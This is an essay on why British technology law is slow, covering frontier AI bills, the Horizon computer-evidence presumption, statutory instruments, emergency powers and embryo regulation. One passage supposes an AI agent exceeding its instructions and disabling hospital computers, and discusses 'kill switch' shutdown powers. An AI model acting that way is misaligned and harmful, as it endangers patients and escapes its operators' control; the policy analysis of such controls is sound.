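Waiting to legislate can be reasonable. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and Ofcom's unpaid fines show that a company with no assets in Britain can ignore a British penalty. The comparison is not exact, because Google and OpenAI have offices in London, but a large developer that disliked British rules could still release its models late in the UK or not at all. Common standards across countries would give developers much less reason to do this. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' goodwill for early access to the models it tests, and a dispute over legislation could put that access at risk.

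The technology has also changed quickly. An Act drafted in 2023 would probably have relied on a training-compute threshold, and Parliament might now be amending it because of inference-time scaling. By waiting, Britain can see which parts of the EU's AI Act work before copying any of them.

These arguments are good for frontier models but much weaker for the uses the human rights committee studied, because Britain does not need US consent to decide how its prisons profile inmates or when its police may scan faces in the street.

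Even for frontier models, waiting for an agreement has a drawback, because the slow parts of legislation come after the decision to legislate. Suppose the G20 talks fail and ministers introduce a bill in January 2028. If it took 40 months to take effect, as the Online Safety Act did from introduction to its child safety duties, it would bind developers in May 2031. The government could shorten this considerably by publishing a draft bill now and letting a committee examine it during the talks. A draft would commit nobody, and ministers could rewrite it to fit whatever the G20 agreed. Writing it would also require them to decide which risks the law is about.

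### A known fault in the law of evidence

Reform of the law on computer evidence has been very slow, even though it involves neither foreign governments nor unpredictable technology. From 1984, courts in England and Wales could accept a computer's record as evidence only if somebody showed that the machine had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reforms, recommended scrapping this condition. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, says the Post Office had pressed for the change because prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. Parliament repealed the condition in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

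The Ministry of Justice explained the presumption in a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not. This is fair enough when both sides can examine the software, but in the Horizon cases only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that the Post Office did not tell the people it prosecuted what it knew about the system, which left them without the means to rebut the presumption. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, most of them in cases that the Post Office itself brought.

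The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office failed in its existing duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. The pre-2000 rule was also weaker than it sounds, because a signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer could satisfy it, and Fujitsu's staff were willing to vouch for Horizon. Still, a rule that made prosecutors prove reliability would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask for the error logs.

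The High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable. Ministers took another five years to ask the public whether the presumption should change, in a call for evidence that closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who had campaigned for the victims, said in a Lords debate that he thought the reform had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

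An amendment was easy to write. Baroness Chakrabarti, also Labour, had proposed one that takes up two lines in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* amendment paper. The first line restores the 1984 condition and the second cancels its repeal. Lord Keen told peers in another part of the debate, published on Parallel Parliament, that the Conservative front bench agreed the presumption should go.

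The government objects that nearly every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so a new burden of proof could delay them all. In a speech collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who has long campaigned on children and technology, complained that governments had used this reply against two earlier bills. She argued that the widespread use of computer evidence is a reason to test it.

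The objection has some force against Chakrabarti's two lines, which could make prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message. But in its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice had already proposed covering only what software generates, such as the output of accounting systems and fraud detectors, and leaving out messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Some cases would be hard to classify, but courts routinely make such distinctions.

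Ministers chose to work through the rules of court procedure, a plan Kidron called a "quick fix". In May 2026 the committee of judges and lawyers that writes those rules approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) also records the committee's concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee signed its next set of rules six weeks later, and the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), do not mention computer evidence. New procedural rules might make it easier for a defendant to question a system's output, but they would leave the presumption in place.

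### Procedure or politics

The stages of a bill delay technology laws far less than disagreement, inattention and ministers' reluctance to take on work whose benefits would come under their successors. Halving the Online Safety Act's active time in Parliament would have saved about seven months out of 93. The AI bill has never reached Parliament, and ministers have resisted the change to the law of evidence even when peers offered them a bill to put it in.

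Procedure does have an indirect effect, because places in the legislative programme are scarce. A department that may not get another technology bill for years has good reason to put everything into the one it has, but bigger bills attract more opposition and take longer to agree. The Online Safety Act grew to more than 240 sections, and the AI bill appears to have run into the same trouble once copyright became attached to it.

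The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill suggests that even a fairly uncontroversial measure has to wait its turn. The same King's Speech of 2024 promised it, and ministers introduced it in November 2025. A year later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office statement that put Burnham's G20 plans before MPs, was still promising to pass it. So the AI bill is missing mainly because ministers lacked the political will, but a minister who had it would probably still have needed two or three years.

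Tax law shows that the wait for parliamentary time is a political choice. The Finance Bill has a place in Parliament's timetable every year, so the Treasury can correct a badly drafted tax rule in the next one and has less need to get everything right at once. A government could similarly reserve a place for a short technology bill in each session without changing any constitutional law. This would have given ministers several chances since 2019 to narrow the presumption about computers, if they had wanted to.

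## Faster routes: ministerial powers and emergency law

Ministers who cannot get a bill into the legislative programme can often change the law by statutory instrument, under powers in existing Acts. Most new British law takes this form. A government can also push a bill through Parliament in a day, and in a grave emergency it can make temporary regulations on almost any subject. All these routes save time by giving Parliament less chance to examine the text, though some reduce scrutiny far more than others.

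### How an instrument becomes law

The Act that creates a power also sets the procedure for using it. Most instruments follow the negative procedure, in which the minister signs the text and it stays law unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. By convention, ministers lay such an instrument before Parliament at least 21 days before it comes into force. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve the text first. Some Acts allow a variant for urgent cases, in which the instrument takes effect at once but lapses unless both Houses approve it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days.

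Parliament can almost never amend an instrument. A peer who supports a set of AI rules but thinks one paragraph is dangerous must accept or reject the whole text. In the Commons, a small committee normally debates an affirmative instrument for up to 90 minutes, and the House then votes without further debate. The House of Commons' *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) lists that day's approval motions under "No debate".

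Parliament very rarely rejects an instrument. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, counted 17 rejections among about 170,000 instruments over 65 years, or one in 10,000. When two Lords committees examined the system in 2021, the Commons had not rejected an instrument since 1979. Ministers do sometimes withdraw a faulty instrument before a vote, so counting only rejections understates Parliament's influence.

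Courts can quash a statutory instrument, but not an Act of Parliament. In early 2023 the Lords refused to let a public order bill define "serious disruption" by protesters as anything "more than minor". The home secretary, Suella Braverman, then made much the same change by instrument, and neither House stopped it. The High Court quashed the instrument in 2024, ruling that "serious" could not mean "more than minor".

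Instruments can also be slow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) cites as an example of delay a rule on microchipping cats, which took nearly five years although 99% of respondents to a call for evidence in 2019 supported it. Ministers already had the power to make the rule by instrument, but they held two more consultations first. The Treasury has now told ministers that they need not always consult the public. That could save many months, but consultation is often the only stage at which outsiders can get an instrument's text changed.

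### Acts that leave the substance to ministers

An instrument can do only what its parent Act allows, so how broad the power is matters at least as much as the procedure. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) accepted that ministers need powers to fill in details that change often, but it was disturbed that governments decided how much power to seek by judging what Parliament would accept. In the conclusions to UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, the committee called it "constitutionally objectionable" to ask for a power merely because ministers have not yet settled their policy.

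In AI law, a power to update a computing threshold could meet the committee's standard, because Parliament would already have decided that models above some size need testing. A power to "make provision about artificial intelligence" would not meet that standard. Lawyers call a bill made up largely of such powers a skeleton bill. Public Law for Everyone's *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Delegated Powers* (2018) relays the committee's view that the 2018 Agriculture Bill was an especially bad example.

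On 24 November 2021 the two Lords committees that examine ministers' powers and instruments published warnings together. Lord Blencathra, who chaired one of them, later told peers that this had never happened before (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 12th January 2023*, 2023). The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021) dealt mainly with the powers in bills, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021) with the instruments made under those powers. Both objected to skeleton bills, a practice that Brexit and the pandemic had made worse. The Law Gazette notes another complaint, that ministers were issuing rules with legal force under names such as "guidance" and "protocols". Lord Hodgson, who chaired the other committee, told Byline Times (*Outside the system*, 2021) that hundreds of laws were reaching the public with "no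 effective scrutiny".

Within six months of the warnings, the secondary legislation committee found further examples of ministers sidelining scrutiny, according to UK Parliament's *What next?* (2022). The practice continued after the governing party changed. In the 2024–26 session, the delegated powers committee condemned the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill three times as a skeleton bill, according to an opposition motion in Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] Debate*. The bill let ministers set safety rules for a vast range of goods.

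Labour had made the opposite case in opposition. Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2025) records an MP quoting the business secretary's 2018 statement that delegated powers carried "a risk of abuse by the Executive". The minister in charge of the bill replied in the same sitting that requiring an Act or a debate for every small technical change would waste parliamentary time. This is a fair defence of letting ministers update the standard for a battery charger, but a much weaker defence of letting them decide which products and companies the law covers. Under pressure from the Lords, the government removed most of the bill's Henry VIII powers and required affirmative votes in more cases.

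### The AI Growth Lab

The government's main plan for stopping old rules from blocking new technology depends on such powers. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed supervised trials, known as sandboxes, for AI products that existing regulation hinders. In a sandbox, approved firms can offer a product to real customers for a limited time while exempt from some of the usual rules. The lab would bring several regulators together, which could help products that fall under more than one. DSIT proposed to run it throughout the UK only where Westminster controls the regulation, so a trial in Scottish schools would probably need Edinburgh's agreement.

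The call for evidence opened on 21 October 2025 and closed on 7 January 2026. In March the minister Baroness Lloyd told peers that the responses would inform legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026)). According to a written answer published by UK Parliament in June, the government had confirmed a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, and in September the Treasury promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. As of early December, more than a year after proposing these powers as a way round slow law-making, the government does not appear to have introduced the bill that would authorise them.

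The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) extends the idea beyond AI, to medicines and crewless ships. The government would legislate for a particular sandbox. Firms would then apply, agree safeguards and test their products under supervision, and officials could pause or stop a trial if risks emerged. If the results were good, ministers could make the change in the law permanent. Wiggin, a law firm, says the original AI proposal would have done this through secondary legislation, which in practice means statutory instruments.

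Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* says this may be "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", and its author, a supporter, hopes it is. The plan's temporary and permanent parts deserve different treatment. A waiver for a dozen closely watched firms can do only limited damage, and ministers can withdraw it. A permanent change applies to every firm, including careless ones that would never have volunteered for a trial. Short trials also reveal little about harms that build up slowly or appear only in wide use, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. The guidance includes a promise to maintain "standards and protections" but does not name any law that ministers could not waive.

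### Passing an Act in days

Parliament can also speed up a bill's stages, because no constitutional rule sets a minimum time between them. *Democracy Denied?* rejected the argument that parliamentary procedure is too slow for urgent events. In Parallel Parliament's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023), an opposition foreign affairs spokesperson cited the response to the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 Parliament took two weeks to pass an Act that made sanctions easier to impose and exposed foreign owners of British property. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it took a single day to pass an Act that let ministers direct a steel company's use of its plant and stop the owner closing its blast furnaces. That Act is probably the closest peacetime precedent for taking control of a data centre.

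Governments sometimes create the urgency themselves. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules behind a British requirement that telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. Ministers did not introduce a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill, until 14 July, three months later. Parliament had three days to consider it before it became law on 17 July. Two MPs challenged the Act in court, and judges eventually ruled that it was inconsistent with EU law.

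The Coronavirus Act 2020 is the largest recent example. Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March, the Commons completed every stage on 23 March, and royal assent followed on 25 March. The Act had 102 sections and 29 schedules, covering matters from emergency registration of nurses to inquests and the detention of people who might be infectious. No committee took evidence on it, and members had almost no time to find mistakes or hear from the people it would affect. The bill already limited most of its powers to two years, and MPs still improved it by pressuring ministers into adding a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep them.

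Haste affected enforcement. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed all 44 charges police had brought under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found every one wrong, because there was no evidence that the people were potentially infectious. Slower scrutiny might not have prevented these errors, since police were also struggling with a separate set of rules, but it would have given them time to learn what each law did.

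Ministers imposed the Covid-19 lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, using the urgent procedure. The first regulations for England took effect on 26 March 2020, but MPs did not debate them until 4 May, more than five weeks later. Over the following two years, ministers laid more than 500 pandemic-related instruments. Nobody could reasonably have expected a full debate before each change in the early weeks, but by the second winter ministers could have planned many of the votes in advance. In a debate on two committee reports, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 6th January 2022* (2022), a peer warned that ministers had carried the habit of making law without prior debate beyond the pandemic, through small changes that each looked efficient.

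### The Civil Contingencies Act

Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare must involve at least one item on a list:

- loss of life, illness, injury or homelessness
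- damage to property
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications, transport or health services

The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. New law must be urgently necessary to deal with it, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. If these conditions hold, the King can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay.

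Within those bounds the regulations can do almost anything an Act can. They can override other laws, confiscate property and ban movement or other activities. But they must be proportionate, and they cannot conscript people, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. Courts can quash them. They lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Unusually, the two Houses can also amend them.

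| Route | Earliest effect | Parliament's vote | Can Parliament amend? | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative instrument | Normally 21 days after laying | Only if a House holds one | Almost never | No |
| Affirmative instrument | After approval, often weeks | Before it takes effect | Almost never | No |
| Urgent affirmative instrument | At once | Often within 28 or 40 days | Almost never | Only without approval |
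| Fast-tracked Act | One day to two weeks | Before it takes effect | Yes | Only if the Act says so |
| Civil Contingencies regulations | At once | Within seven days of laying | Yes | After 30 days |

No government used these powers in the Act's first two decades, even for the pandemic. Ministers said the powers were for sudden emergencies, and that the 1984 Act and a new bill could deal with the virus. That was a defensible reading of the test about existing law. It also let them avoid a vote within a week and new regulations every month, strict safeguards that do little good if ministers can choose a looser route.

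### What existing law would allow in an AI emergency

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, goes beyond its instructions and starts disabling hospital computers from a data centre near London. The Act would almost certainly apply, because lives and health services would be at risk. Ministers could order the operator to cut the power, require telecoms companies to block traffic, take over the building and make it a crime to refuse. Narrower powers might be enough. For instance, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have Ofcom suspend a telecoms provider's service to protect public safety or national security. Most companies would probably co-operate without an order.

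The Act fits other AI incidents badly. Fake videos released two days before an election, or the theft of millions of medical records, might threaten nothing on the welfare list. The terrorism route would not help if an AI system had malfunctioned, because terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. It is also unclear whether ministers could act on a warning alone. If tests showed that an unreleased model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, ministers could argue that the model was itself a threatening situation. That argument would be good if the model's release was a day away, but poor if the developer had no plans to release it. The Act is also unsuited to lasting controls, such as licensing developers.

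*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by the Labour MP, would have let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in a security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office argued against "kill switch" proposals on the grounds that British regulations cannot shut down computers in other countries. It told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government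 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

The Cabinet Office is right about foreign models, but its objection does not apply to an agent running in a British data centre. A better objection is that emergency law already covers much of that case. A dedicated power could still help if it required operators to prepare a way to isolate one system quickly, because a data centre may also hold hospital records and payment systems that ministers would not want to switch off. But a government could also use the power to silence its opponents, whose websites run in data centres too.

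In practice, a government may lack a plan for using its emergency powers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister said the government was taking "the first steps" towards deciding how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026). Officials would need to know which system was responsible, where it was running, whom to call and what else would stop working if it were shut down. A minister may be able to sign regulations in minutes, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in the hours officials take to find this out.

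Narayan also said that ministers were considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against loss of control over AI, and would discuss proposals with parliamentarians. One week later the government tabled the clause on inspecting and testing AI companies. Smith complains that the government tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments, probably leaving a single day to scrutinise it. The power could apply broadly, because a developer might fall under the bill if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

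Secondary legislation will supply much of the detail. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that this legislation and consultation with industry will follow the new clause, and Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says many of the bill's other main reforms also need secondary legislation. Ministers had introduced the cyber bill eleven months earlier, so they had time to give Parliament more than a few days with the clause, though they could reasonably answer that a separate AI bill might take years.

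### Safeguards that keep the speed

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless Parliament renews it. It suits emergencies because it does not delay the law's passage. The hurried Act of 2014 on communications data was due to expire at the end of 2016, and by then Parliament had passed a replacement after independent reviews and months of committee work on a draft. However, an expiry date can become a formality. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and this temporary law and its successors lasted for a quarter of a century. The six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act had another weakness, because MPs had to keep or end its temporary powers as a single package. The steel Act of 2025 has no sunset clause.

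A review date is gentler than an expiry date, because ministers must publish an assessment but the law continues whatever it concludes. This makes sense for long-term rules that companies have based investments on and whose sudden expiry would do harm. Reviews are easy to neglect, and an independent reviewer with a right to information will usually find out more than the department that wrote the rule.

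The super-affirmative procedure lets Parliament influence the wording of an instrument, which it normally cannot do. The minister publishes a draft, typically 60 days before asking for approval, and must consider committees' recommendations. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 uses the procedure for some Henry VIII powers, which under that Act let ministers amend other Acts to reduce regulatory burdens. The original version was so broad that critics called it the "Abolition of Parliament Bill". The government narrowed it to require that a minister be satisfied that a change was proportionate and removed no necessary protection, and to let a committee of either House block the change. Ministers have used the power sparingly. A 60-day wait would be too long in an emergency, but it would do little harm at the end of a sandbox trial, since the firms could go on operating under the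 temporary rules. Parliament could therefore allow trials to start by ordinary affirmative instrument and require the super-affirmative procedure before any waiver became permanent.

It is often better to limit what a power can be used for than to add stages to the process of using it. An Act could let ministers lower a computing threshold at once but require Parliament's approval to raise it, so that they could not quietly exempt systems. A shutdown power could cover only systems in the UK that threatened life or essential services, and require the minister to isolate the faulty system, where possible, before closing a whole data centre. Each order could lapse after seven days unless both Houses approved it, as regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act do. The minister could still act within the hour but would have to explain the decision to Parliament before the vote.

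## A standing regulator: how Britain has governed embryo research and gene technology

A minister's power to change the law by statutory instrument is easiest to defend where Parliament has already settled the principles. Parliament did so for human embryos in 1990, and the result is the best evidence that Britain's existing arrangements can keep pace with a fast-moving science. Since 1991 one specialist regulator has licensed every British laboratory and clinic that creates or uses embryos outside the body. In that time scientists have learned to clone mammals, grow human stem cells and edit genes, and Parliament has overhauled the regulator's founding Act only once.

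### From the first IVF birth to the 1990 Act

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. Doctors had fertilised the egg in a laboratory and placed the embryo in her mother's womb. Ministers did not appoint a committee of inquiry until 1982. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in July 1984.

The committee had to decide whether scientists could experiment on embryos and then destroy them. In an interview carried by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Warnock recalled that there were "absolutely no precedents" and that some people described such research as murder. Three of the 16 members opposed it altogether. The majority recommended a compromise in which the law would give an embryo some protection, though less than a person has, and would allow research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence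 from a new authority. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that shows where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Inspectors could check compliance with a limit set in days even if people disputed the moral importance of that exact stage.

Parliament came close to banning the research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped it, and the bill failed only because opponents used up its debating time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body the same year. In 1989 ministers introduced a bill with alternative clauses, one permitting research and one prohibiting it. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, thought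 it the most important bill the government had considered in two decades. The parties did not tell their MPs how to vote, and in April 1990 MPs chose to permit research by 364 to 193.

The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), began licensing in August 1991, 13 years after the birth in Oldham. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report*, a chapter on the committee's influence, calls it extraordinary that a system based on recommendations made only six years after that birth has lasted so well. The delay between the recommendations and the law probably helped, because a law passed in 1985 might well have banned embryo research. By 1990 MPs had heard years of argument about what the research could achieve. Days before they voted, a London team that included the fertility doctor Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested for inherited disease.

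### Fixed limits and flexible licences

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Some activities cannot be licensed at all, such as placing a human embryo in an animal or keeping one after the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. Within these limits, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides case by case. Researchers must show that a project serves one of the purposes listed in the Act and that it needs human embryos. The HFEA inspects the premises, sets conditions and can withdraw the licence.

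Doctors and embryo researchers may sit on the authority but may not chair it. Baroness Deech, a lawyer who chaired it from 1994 to 2002, told peers that its members had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

Ministers can extend parts of the system through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The 1990 Act allowed research for purposes related to reproduction and inherited disease. After scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, they wanted to study treatments for other illnesses. About two years later, in December 2000, MPs voted by 366 to 174 in a free vote to add serious disease to the permitted purposes.

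The Act defined an embryo partly by reference to fertilisation, which a cloned embryo never goes through. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, so nobody had clear power to stop a doctor from implanting one. Within three weeks Parliament made implanting a cloned embryo a crime. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the highest court agreed in 2003 that Parliament had meant the Act to regulate live human embryos however they were made.

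A 2008 Act then rewrote the definition of "embryo". The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended, lets ministers widen the meaning of "embryo", "eggs" or "sperm" by regulation when developments in science or medicine make this desirable, though they may not add anything that contains animal DNA. A committee of MPs and peers had examined the 2008 legislation in draft and persuaded ministers to drop a plan to merge the HFEA with another regulator.

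Some new techniques needed no change in the law. By early 2016 the HFEA had licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos with CRISPR, work that HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) describes as the first of its kind outside China. The project served a purpose the law already allowed, and the researchers would destroy the embryos within 14 days. According to HFEA (2024), the regulator has also scanned for new techniques since 2004, in a yearly cycle that draws on journals, conferences and an international group of experts.

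Winston, now a Labour peer, told the Lords in the June 2026 debate that the HFEA was "no longer fit for purpose". Inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although it had changed nothing they had praised. Because of this, a leading embryologist there gave up embryo research. Baroness Nargund, a fertility specialist on the HFEA's board, pointed out that multiple births from IVF, which are risky for mothers and babies, had fallen from 30% in the 1990s to 3%. Better methods of growing and freezing embryos explain part of that fall, but the HFEA also set clinics a target and published their results.

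### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. To prevent this, embryologists in Newcastle fertilise the mother's egg, take out the nuclear DNA of both parents and put it into a donor's fertilised egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The child inherits nearly all its DNA from the parents but has mostly the donor's mitochondria. The British approval process took about 20 years from laboratory licence to published results.

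| Step | Date | Years since previous step (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| HFEA licenses laboratory research in Newcastle | 2005 | – |
| Parliament lets ministers permit treatment by regulation | 2008 | 3 |
| Expert panel's first scientific review | 2011 | 2.5 |
| Both Houses approve the regulations | February 2015 | 4 |
| HFEA licenses the Newcastle clinic | March 2017 | 2 |
| HFEA approves the first patients | 2018 | 1 |
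| First births become public | 2023 | 5 |
| Clinic reports eight births | July 2025 | 2 |

The 2008 Act barred clinics from implanting any embryo with altered DNA, but let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. MPs had therefore accepted the principle years before the treatment was ready, while keeping a vote on the detail. By 2014 the expert panel had reviewed the evidence three times, an independent ethics inquiry had reported, and the HFEA and the health department had both consulted the public. Ministers laid the regulations in December 2014. The Commons debated them for only 90 minutes, which was enough because the public argument had already run for years, and passed them on a free vote in February 2015 by 382 to 128.

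The regulations took effect in October 2015. In *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, Pocklington (2025) recalls writing a post that day asking whether "three-parent babies", as the tabloids called them, would now arrive. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review before proceeding. It says it assesses every patient individually and that only people at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease qualify. Newcastle Hospitals reported that 22 patients had undergone the procedure, with eight births and one further pregnancy. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the children was either undetectable or well below the level that causes symptoms. The eight children, the oldest little more than two, are too few and too young to show whether the method is safe in the long term.

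Wellcome, a charity that funded some of the research, describes Britain's handling of mitochondrial donation as policy keeping pace. This is fair to Parliament, which had the law ready before scientists had finished their safety reviews. The longest wait came later, between the first approvals and the first publicly known births. Scientific American notes that only one clinic has a licence. Few women qualify, and the pandemic interrupted fertility treatment. Some patients elsewhere went ahead sooner. In 2016 a New York doctor announced that a Jordanian couple had a baby by a related method after treatment in Mexico.

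Secrecy was a more serious fault. Parliament had agreed to a cautious experiment, but for years hardly anyone outside could follow it. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticises how little the public learned before 2025, beyond a 2023 newspaper report that gave no exact number of births. The clinic had good reason to protect families' privacy, but it could have published yearly totals of treatments and pregnancies without naming anyone.

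### Where the Act no longer fits

The drafters expected science to change but gave much less thought to the fertility business. Ministers can widen definitions by regulation, while the HFEA's own powers are fixed in the Act. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, the HFEA complains that the way it regulates has not changed since 1990. The number of IVF patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, and patients now pay privately for 73% of treatment. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic. It can suspend or remove a clinic's licence, but this also harms patients who are partway through treatment.

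The HFEA also cannot regulate companies that arrange treatment online and leave the medical procedures to licensed clinics. Days before Christmas 2024, one such company, Apricity, emailed its patients to say it would close on 1 January. Baroness Owen told the Lords about a couple who were waiting for an embryo transfer and found that the regulator could not intervene.

The HFEA formally asked for new law in November 2023, in *Modernising fertility law*. According to its announcement, it made 15 proposals in four areas, including patient safety and future science. In June 2026 a minister told peers that the current session of Parliament was too full for reform, and a month later the government was still considering a range of changes, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*. PoliticsHome complains that the government has never formally replied. Even a respected regulator with a detailed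 plan has to compete for a place in the legislative programme, and nearly three years later there is still no bill.

The 14-day limit is also under pressure. The limit's long survival is weaker evidence of good design than it seems, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that the limit had little if any effect on scientists when Parliament set it, and they began asking for an extension once they could reach it. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, and the HFEA has since recommended a longer limit.

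On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, recommended raising the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 30. For each project that went beyond day 14, researchers would have to justify a specific limit, which the HFEA would enforce. Supporters hope that the work will reduce miscarriages and improve IVF. Smajdor replies that these benefits are speculative and that the scientists who promise them stand to gain most. Changing the limit requires an Act of Parliament. Deech suggested letting ministers change it by statutory instrument, which would be quicker, but participants in the Nuffield Council's public dialogue wanted a clear limit in law. A fixed maximum with shorter limits for individual projects would give researchers more flexibility without letting ministers change the maximum.

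Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm to imitate early development, are harder to fit into this system. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that research on them falls outside existing British regulation, apart from a voluntary code published in 2024. Ministers could perhaps use their power to widen the definition of "embryo", but all the rules on embryos would then apply to models. The council thinks this would be disproportionate, and a similar legal interpretation in Australia effectively halted the research there. The council wants Parliament to recognise models as a separate category, ban implanting them and let the regulator try out rules in a sandbox. In July 2025 a minister said, in a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025), that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate them.

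Parliament still has time to act before viable human eggs and sperm can be grown from stem cells. In 2023 researchers produced mice with two biological fathers, and some scientists predicted viable human cells in about seven years. Deech told peers that the present law would allow such cells in research but not in reproduction, which is a safe default. If Parliament wants to permit their use in treatment, it will also have to decide who counts as a parent.

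British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the rules allow. Some patients have already got round the Act by using data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to American companies for polygenic scoring. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate a future child's risk of common diseases, or its likely height or intelligence. The HFEA can control the tests a clinic offers, but it can hardly stop a patient from asking for a particular embryo without saying why.

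The Act is strictest on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on. A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that twins had been born from edited embryos. A British clinic that tried this would commit a serious crime, and ministers cannot lift the ban by regulation except for mitochondrial disease.

### Genes outside the clinic

Companies now make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. A malicious customer could try to buy parts of a dangerous virus, so in October 2024 the government published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to check both the sequence and the buyer. Licensing works for embryo research because the research happens in a known place under a named person. Someone who wants dangerous DNA, however, can look for the supplier that checks least, so a few careless companies can undermine the precautions of all the others.

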